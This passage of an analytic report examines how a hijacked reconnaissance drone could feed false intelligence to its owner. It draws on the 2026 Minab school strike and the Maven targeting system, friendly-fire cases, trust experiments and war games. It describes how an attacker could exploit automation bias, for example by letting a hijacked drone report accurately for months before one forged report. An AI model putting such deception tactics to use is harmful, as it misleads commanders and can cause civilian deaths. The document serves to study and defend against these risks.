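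The false tracks also do not seem to have fooled any navy. In BBC News' *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said that warships "in times of tension and war would never use AIS", so a professional would hardly treat an AIS track as proof of an attack. The British Ministry of Defence reported no operational impact, but warned that such manipulation could cause a serious incident. Newspaper readers and politicians may be easier to mislead, and they can press a government to respond.

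AIS was easy to falsify because it is open, but that also let hobbyists, journalists and an analyst who normally tracks fishing boats catch the forgeries. Only a few people with security clearances could check Ardovia's drone feed, and they would have more reason to trust it than AIS data.

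## Errors without a hijacker: the Iran war of 2026

Armies also act on false information that no enemy planted. These ordinary errors are the baseline for judging a deliberate falsehood. If an army's checks already miss them, a hijacker can more easily get false intelligence through, and investigators may later mistake the deception for an ordinary error.

Several such errors have occurred in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. On the first day, American missiles destroyed a primary school that the US military had listed as a military site. In March, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American fighter jets, and on December 4 an American aircraft brought down another American fighter jet.

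### The school in Minab

Two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, shortly after 11 a.m. Airwars (2026), a group that counts civilian deaths in war, lists at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children no older than 13. Early reports, made when doctors could not identify many of the bodies, gave higher numbers, often 168. A local prosecutor lowered that figure to 156 in April.

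The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analyzed by reporters and experts for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) notes that the base was still less than 100 yards away. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have read about the school online.

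The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East. People familiar with the strike gave the Washington Post different accounts of the entry. One said the military had identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. An official told Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, that the military mistook the school for part of the naval base.

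The missiles probably hit the building the planners had aimed at. In September a UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had struck the school by accident (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on a sports facility were war crimes (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). An aimed strike is still compatible with a bad database entry, because planners can aim at a building without knowing what it is.

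### A correction in the wrong system

In June, Bloomberg reported how the US military had lost a correction to that entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the version in the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which planners develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, although government auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

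In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. Each review probably made the entry look better supported, even though nobody had added evidence. The effect resembles circular reporting, with an old judgment treated as confirmation of itself.

The age of the images only partly explains the error. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the play area were there. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), which summarized American press reports. If these dates are right, the military's images already contained evidence that the site was a school,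 and the reviewers missed or misunderstood it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers a plausible reason. The changes were subtle, and a reviewer who did not compare newer pictures with older ones had little cause to doubt that the site was military.

The military's software also gave warnings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites CNN's earlier report that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Such an alert shows only that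 an entry is old. If a large share of the entries are old, staff will see alerts constantly and may start dismissing them routinely.

Several other checks could have caught the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. Reviewers would normally also look over each target in the last day or two before a strike. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's later reporting. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

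The number of targets made all of this harder. Central Command had hit 5,500 by March 11, the twelfth day of the war. If, for illustration, one entry in 1,000 was wrong in a way that endangered civilians, attacks on 5,500 targets would include five or six such errors on average, and the chance of having none would be less than 1%. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's early AI work, did not accept this as an excuse. He said that a command must check its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people to do it as early as 2017.

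### What Maven did and what staff expected

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines surveillance, sensor, intelligence and logistics data in one program for planning strikes. Staff arrange a strike by clicking and dragging, and the program helps them rank targets and choose munitions. Albergotti says this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarizes documents.

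According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning for the Iran war, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones like the base in Minab, which the military had probably listed long before.

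According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes, military records still described the school site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people always make the final decision on what to shoot, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made that decision in Minab.

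So Maven appears to have passed on an old human mistake in its inputs, along with a recommendation. None of the published accounts suggests that it misread a picture of the school or invented the site.

According to CCTV's summary of the September reporting, some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, but it may also be accurate. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the database, Palantir supplied the software and Central Command chose the targets. Each could easily have assumed that another was checking whether the entries were still correct.

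If CNN's sources are also right, senior commanders bypassed some alerts, and some of their staff counted on others that did not exist. The staff's mistake looks like automation bias, though a few officials' recollections aren't enough to establish how common it was or how much it mattered.

One can reasonably argue that AI had little to do with the deaths. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The US might well have hit the school without Maven. But Albergotti was writing in March, months before officials described the misplaced trust in the system, and as far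 as anyone has reported, nobody told the AI to do such a search. Maven also sped up the making of target lists but not the work of finding out what was inside a building.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. These changes came after the strike, which suggests that the function some staff had relied on was missing or weak in February. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

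### The official American position

Almost everything known about these failures comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper came closest when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Video showed a Tomahawk, an American missile, hitting a building near the school, and Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but it has none. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been the cause. But he also doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

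People inside the military knew much more early on. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage review indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. By early July, Central Command had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence. Another official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

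A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to lawmakers. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had announced no release date.

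Ardovia's government would also learn what happened before it learned why. It could establish within hours that its own shells had killed the border guards. Finding out whether the report that prompted the shelling came from a hacked drone, a software fault or an old database entry could take months, and Belmark would have to decide on its response long before that. The explanation might also be embarrassing, which would give Ardovia's officials a reason to delay releasing it.

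### Jets shot down by their own side

The aircraft losses concern a different kind of error, in which the people firing misidentify the aircraft. The usual protection is identification friend or foe, in which a radar or another aircraft sends a coded radio challenge and a device on the friendly aircraft returns the right answer. A missing answer does not prove an aircraft is hostile, because equipment fails and crews sometimes use the wrong settings. So the people on watch also consider the aircraft's height, speed and direction, and what they expect to see.

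Kuwait, an American ally, shot down three American F-15E jets in the early days of the war, as Toropin (2026) notes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The losses show that even a close ally's crewed jets can be shot down by mistake, though it is hard to say which check failed without knowing why the Kuwaitis fired.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that two days later Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way. The pilot ejected and survived. Central Command said the incident followed several drone and missile threats from the Revolutionary Guards against ships and American forces. People who have just faced real attacks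 expect another one, so they are more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft in the wrong place for an enemy.

Iran's armed forces had said the day before that another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, while the Iranian news agency Mehr gave a conflicting account. If the preliminary finding holds, the Iranian military was right about the main point before Washington had publicly explained the cause, but few people outside Iran would have believed it. Ardovia might likewise not believe Belmark if Belmark truthfully said that there had never been any launchers.

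On December 6 the Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term covers mistaken identification, technical faults and, in principle, false reports from an enemy, so the public cannot tell from it which of these happened.

### The drone attack on Tower 22

In January 2024 American forces may have made the opposite error. A drone struck Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens more. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two officials who said the next day that an American drone had been returning to the base at the same time. The hostile drone flew in low, and the defenders may have mistaken it for the returning one. The officials said this was why nobody tried to shoot it down.

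This account does not establish the cause, because it was preliminary and came from anonymous officials within a day of the attack. A simpler possibility is that the base's radar missed the drone because it flew low, which would also explain why the crew held its fire. The two explanations call for different remedies, since better radar would help crews detect drones but would do little to stop them from misidentifying the ones they see.

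The White House blamed Iranian-backed groups and promised to retaliate, but said it did not want a war with Iran. American officials treated the attack as deliberate, regardless of what happened on the radar screen. If a hijacked Ardovian drone crashed into an Ardovian base, the suspect might be less clear, because the wreckage would be Ardovia's own.

### What a hijacked drone could exploit

If the early account of Tower 22 is correct, the attackers benefited from a coincidence that they would not have needed with a hijacked drone. A hijacked drone would be the one the base was expecting, with the right shape and a working identification device, and it might arrive on schedule. Identification friend or foe checks the equipment on board, so it would not reveal that someone else was giving the orders. This matters most for takeover, where the attacker could fly the drone over its owner's positions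 or into them.

Efforts to prevent friendly fire could make air-defense crews slower to fire at a hijacked drone. If crews demand more proof before firing, they will shoot down fewer friends but let more enemies through. An army that has lost several jets to its own side has good reason to demand more proof, especially before firing at something that gives the correct identification, as a hijacked drone could.

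The reforms after Minab have a similar weakness. The natural remedy for an old image is a new one, and the quickest way to get one is often to send a drone. But a false report from a hijacked drone would have a current date, so a check for outdated intelligence would pass it. An army that has just been misled by its database may even trust the drone more. Maven's new ability to flag inconsistencies could help if another source covered the same road and showed no launchers, but not if the drone were the only source.

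A false report and an old database entry could also reinforce each other. If Ardovia's database still listed an abandoned depot as active and a hacked drone reported vehicles there, each would seem to confirm the other, but neither would be independent evidence of what was there. Analysts would have to notice that the depot's listing was many years old. In Minab, the American system did not ensure that analysts noticed the age of an entry.

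But a deceiver has to break into a network and keep a forged video consistent with the terrain. Neither was needed to make the school look like a base, because nobody had corrected its database entry for about ten years. Unlike an outdated entry, however, Belmark can adapt, choosing a falsehood that suits the Ardovian commander's fears and sending it on the evening when he is most likely to believe it. The accidents therefore give no reliable estimate of how often deception would succeed. They are also a biased sample, because errors that analysts catch before a strike rarely become news.

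Minab differs from the scenario in timing as well. The school was a fixed target on a list, and the military had years to correct the entry and at least some time to check it before the strike, while Ardovia's commander has only minutes. But a planner working through a list of thousands may give each target less thought than a commander gives to a single decision that could start a war, so the commander is not necessarily more likely to be wrong.

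Ordinary errors would also help hide the hijacking afterward. Suppose that for every hacked report that led to a strike, there were 20 accidental errors that looked the same from outside. An investigator with no further evidence should then put the chance of a hack at about 5%. Ardovia's claim of a hijacking could therefore sound like an excuse even if it were true.

Finally, the United States and Iran were already at war when the missiles hit the school, so the strike is weak evidence on whether such an error can start a war. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is closer to the scenario in that respect, because the United States and China were at peace. American forces bombed the embassy during the Kosovo war because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. TRT World quotes George Tenet, then the CIA's director, who told Congress that database maintenance had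 "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin". Many people in China did not believe that the bombing was an accident, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings there, but the two countries did not go to war.

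## Experiments on how far people trust AI-based intelligence

After the Minab strike, officials recalled that some colleagues had relied too heavily on software, but nobody could rerun the decision without it. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment by giving people advice, varying whether it comes from an AI or a person and whether it is right, and counting how often people follow it. This can reveal automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgment over a program's output even when the program is more reliable.

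Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile crews, who routinely defaulted to the automated settings, killed three friendly airmen. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

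In several recent experiments, military participants trusted AI less than a human source or hardly reacted to it. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the conditions that made participants cautious would often be missing when Ardovia's drone reports the launchers.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, about 1,000 in each, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. The countries included China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. Participants learned which features to look for and practiced five times with feedback. They then had ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and part of the aircraft hidden.

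In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing extensive testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed an AI depended on their background in AI, measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. However, few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI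 correctly.

Participants followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but when both were still in testing, they followed the AI more often.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of five, and random guessing would average 2.5. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Ardovia's commander cannot see the road where the launchers are supposed to be, so he is more like the participants who were guessing.

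### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's recommendation against the picture.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%.

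Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public in 45.1%, which they treat as algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate distrust. The analysis covers 516 rounds with cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no answer to change.

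Cadets gave more weight to an adviser's testing record than to whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the difference between AI and human advisers was negligible. Relying on test records is normally sensible, but it would not protect Ardovia, because hijacking a drone does not change its test record.

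Military training may explain why the cadets did better, though the researchers say they cannot prove this. The cadets also knew more about AI, identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52%, and took the survey three years later. They still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act because an AI raises no alarm, which is the relevant mistake when a hijacked drone hides a real threat.

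### Decisions to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) studies a decision closer to the one Ardovia's commander faces. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

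*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

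The extra detail can both help and mislead Ardovia's commander. If the software shows him a picture of the launchers, their coordinates and the features that led it to choose the label, he can check whether the model interpreted the picture sensibly. But if Belmark forged the picture, the software will point to realistic wheels and launch tubes in the forgery. The explanation may then remove his hesitation without giving him any independent evidence that the launchers exist.

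These results also seem to conflict with press accounts of the war in Gaza, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The paper, as quoted by a reader commenting on Schneier's post, cites reports that some Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reporting was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. An operator who distrusts the software may also approve targets quickly because he has a long queue or has been ordered to accept its output.

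Participants in an Australian experiment barely reacted to AI. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes tests on 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control, watching 12 short videos and deciding in each whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. The stranger might be carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a camera. Some videos had labels that imitated the output of recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

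Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely.

More importantly, the trainees could see the stranger, whereas Ardovia's commander may have only a symbol on a map, or a label and a small image. The Australian result is therefore most reassuring for an army that sends decision-makers the video along with the label and lets them watch it before they fire.

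### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. An earlier article of his, in a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes what appears to be the same survey, with nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. Each officer read descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy and the number of civilians it killed.

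On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was:

| Description of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers trusted AI about 0.07 more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. This is understandable, because collecting intelligence doesn't directly kill anyone. But in the scenario, the drone only collects intelligence, and the commander fires because of that intelligence. If officers are less cautious about AI that seems harmless, they may be less cautious about the drone that Belmark would interfere with.

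The survey measures what officers say about trust, and Lushenko notes that it does not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers who distrust a system may still use it. Lushenko argued in a 2023 article that US officers can approve AI technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem.

In November 2023 he gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission.

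One senior officer raised the possibility of deliberate interference, writing that if China had adopted the same technology, it might also have adopted counters that "could compromise the tech". On average, though, telling officers that an adversary used the technology made no clear difference to their trust.

### Trust after an error

The best-known work on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts rather than weapons. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose between relying on a statistical model and a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

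Later research qualifies this finding. In 2018, the same three psychologists reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that members of the public often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals in their research gave such advice less weight than the public did, which made their estimates less accurate. So people don't dislike algorithms in general, but seeing one fail can make them less willing to use it, and experts may be less willing to begin with.

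A good record, by contrast, can make people trust an aid too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An attacker could exploit this by letting a hijacked drone report accurately for months, then sending one false report when staff have almost stopped checking.

Participants in the experiments described here were never told that an enemy had tampered with the system. An attack might affect trust differently from an ordinary error. If a drone wrongly reports launchers once in 20 quiet evenings, its owner can expect roughly the same error rate next month. After an attack, the past error rate is a poor guide because the enemy chooses when the next false report comes and may have access to other drones too. But people may regain trust in a hacked drone more easily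 than in a badly designed one, since engineers can tell them they have found and fixed the vulnerability.

### How much one report should count

To say whether a commander trusts a report too much, one needs an idea of how much trust it deserves. Every input in the following example is an assumption:

- Before the report, there is a 10% chance that launchers are at the border.
- When launchers are there, a drone that nobody has hijacked reports them 90% of the time.
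- When they are not there, it reports them anyway 5% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 evenings like this. Launchers are present on 100 of them, and the drone reports them on 90. They are absent on the other 900, and the drone gives a false alarm on 45. It therefore reports launchers on 135 evenings and is right on 90 of them, so a report raises the chance that launchers are there from 10% to about 67%. (A commander might easily assume 90%, but that is how often the drone detects real launchers, not how often its reports are true.)

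Now assume also a 10% chance that Belmark has hijacked the drone, and that a hijacked drone always reports launchers, whether or not they are there. The 1,000 evenings then look like this:

| | Launchers present | Launchers absent |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 100 | 900 |
| Reports when the drone is not hijacked | 90% of 90 = 81 | 5% of 810 = 40.5 |
| Reports when the drone is hijacked | 10 | 90 |
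| All reports | 91 | 130.5 |

The commander receives the same report as before, but it is now true in only about 41% of cases (91 out of 221.5).

Next, suppose a second source, which Belmark has not hijacked, looks at the same place. It is as accurate as the drone, and its errors are independent of the drone's. It confirms 90% of the 91 true reports, or about 81.9, and 5% of the 130.5 false ones, or about 6.5. If it agrees with the drone, the chance that launchers are there rises to 81.9 out of 88.4, or about 93%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%, slightly lower than before the drone's report.

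A second source that repeats the drone's feed will agree with it whether the feed is true or false, so it leaves the chance at 41%. In the same way, a second ship-tracking website added almost no evidence for the false warship positions. Two drones of the same model are not fully independent either, because a flaw that let Belmark into one might let it into the other. A dummy launcher could also deceive both sources without any hacking.

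Better recognition software would not help much. Even if an unhijacked drone never missed a launcher and never gave a false alarm, a 10% chance of hijacking would mean that its report could make the commander only about 53% sure that launchers were present. The commander's expectations matter more. If he already thought there was a 50% chance of launchers, the original drone's report would raise it to about 86%, even allowing for hijacking. This is one reason for Belmark to send its false report during a crisis, when he is more likely to expect launchers.

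The assumption that a hijacked drone always reports launchers is also too simple, because Belmark would be unlikely to reveal its real ones. If it used the drone to hide launchers when they were present and report them when there were none, a report would be true only about 38% of the time.

### After Ardovia discovers the hijacking

If the commander believes the false report, he shells the border guards. If Ardovia then discovers that Belmark hacked the drone, its staff may make the opposite mistake and reject true reports. Suppose they now think there is a 50% chance that Belmark controls any given drone. With the other assumptions unchanged, a report of launchers would raise the chance that they exist from 10% to only about 17%. Belmark could then move real launchers to the border, and Ardovia's staff could disbelieve the drones' correct reports.

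Ardovia's commanders would also have a more personal reason to hesitate. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer who has just seen a colleague kill border guards because of a false report may wait for more evidence next time, even if the delay gives real launchers time to fire.

So Belmark may benefit from the hijacking even after Ardovia has exposed it. Belmark might even reveal the hijacking, or claim others that never happened, much as an Iranian commander claimed in 2019 that his forces had controlled American drones. Such claims are easy to make and hard to disprove without revealing secrets. However, Belmark would have to weigh the benefit against the anger that an admission would cause.

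Some of Ardovia's distrust would be justified. Until its engineers know how Belmark got in, a 50% suspicion may be reasonable, and staff who ignored it would be showing automation bias. If the engineers fix the vulnerability and test the drones, but staff still reject the drones' reports, that would look more like algorithm aversion.

A second source would limit the damage in the meantime. Even with a 50% suspicion that the drone had been hijacked, confirmation from an independent source as accurate as the one above would raise the probability that launchers were present to about 78%. The loss of trust would do the most harm along stretches of the border that only one drone can watch.

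## War games on drones, hacking and AI advisers

The experiments on trust end once a person has accepted or rejected a report. To study what governments might do next, researchers run war games, in which players act as officers or officials in an invented crisis and write down how they would respond. Researchers can repeat the same crisis with one detail changed, which they can't do with a real one. But a war game can't predict a real crisis, partly because players lose nothing by being reckless. In some recent games, the players are language models, AI systems that read and write text.

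No published war game appears to test the whole scenario of a hijacked drone feeding its owner false intelligence. The closest ones involve a drone that an enemy shoots down, a command system that an enemy can hack, or an AI weapon that misfires.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compared how people with military experience respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. He randomly divided 28 of them into seven teams, each playing American military planners. In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring US ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people on board killed. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

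All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that had lost a drone did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes either way, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

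Lin-Greenberg gives a practical explanation and an emotional one. A drone is cheap and replaceable, so its owner has less need to destroy the missile site that shot it down, and its loss causes less anger. The discussions supported the practical explanation more, since even the teams that had lost a crew talked mostly about preventing further attacks. But emotion played some part. A colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while a player on a drone team joked about where to bury the survivors.

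A survey of 158 US military officers gave a similar result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average chose milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

The players had military backgrounds and were not elected leaders, and no opposing team reacted to their decisions. They also knew who had shot down the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg warns that restraint may wear off after repeated losses, especially in a country with few drones. Restraint may also encourage attacks, because a government that expects little retaliation has less reason to hold fire. Vercesi's *The Remote Revolution* describes a February 2026 talk in which Lin-Greenberg paired the calming effect of drones with "moral hazard",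 the tendency to take more risks when the consequences are less severe.

### The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump said the next day that he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought this was disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

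The drone cost about $130 million, roughly 30 times as much as a Predator, so low cost can't explain the restraint. Trump said that having somebody on board "would have made a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) goes further and credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. The absence of a crew probably helped, but the United States still came within minutes of an attack that might have killed many people, so losing an uncrewed aircraft does not guarantee a calm response. Trump also cited the expected Iranian deaths, which he might have wanted to avoid even if the aircraft had carried a crew.

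Two incidents between Turkey and Russia, a month apart, offer a cleaner comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. More recently, MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quoted Lin-Greenberg as saying that in many cases where countries use drones, "we don't see that escalation".

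Washington and Tehran never agreed on where the RQ-4 had been, but the immediate crisis passed. Such a dispute would be harder to leave unresolved if people had died. Diverting a drone by spoofing could also make the dispute worse, because the drone's owner might sincerely believe that it had never crossed the border.

### Players who doubted their own systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied a far more dangerous weakness, one in the systems leaders use to order a nuclear launch. They ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams, in countries including the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbor had seized one of its regions. In a second, more intense crisis, the neighbor invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

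Some teams learned that the neighbor could probably hack their nuclear command system and stop them from launching. Others learned that they could do this to the neighbor, that both sides could do it, or that neither could. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the more intense one, the results were:

| Who could hack the other side | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Only the team | 21% |
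| Both the team and its neighbor | 11% |
| Only the neighbor | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

The average group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is only about six teams. Still, the pattern contradicts the common fear that a government will strike first if it thinks it may soon lose control of its weapons.

Doubt about their own systems mostly made the players more careful. When only their own side had a weakness, 60% of players said it had led to nuclear restraint in the milder crisis, and 48% said so in the more intense one. Some explained that they weren't sure their weapons would work.

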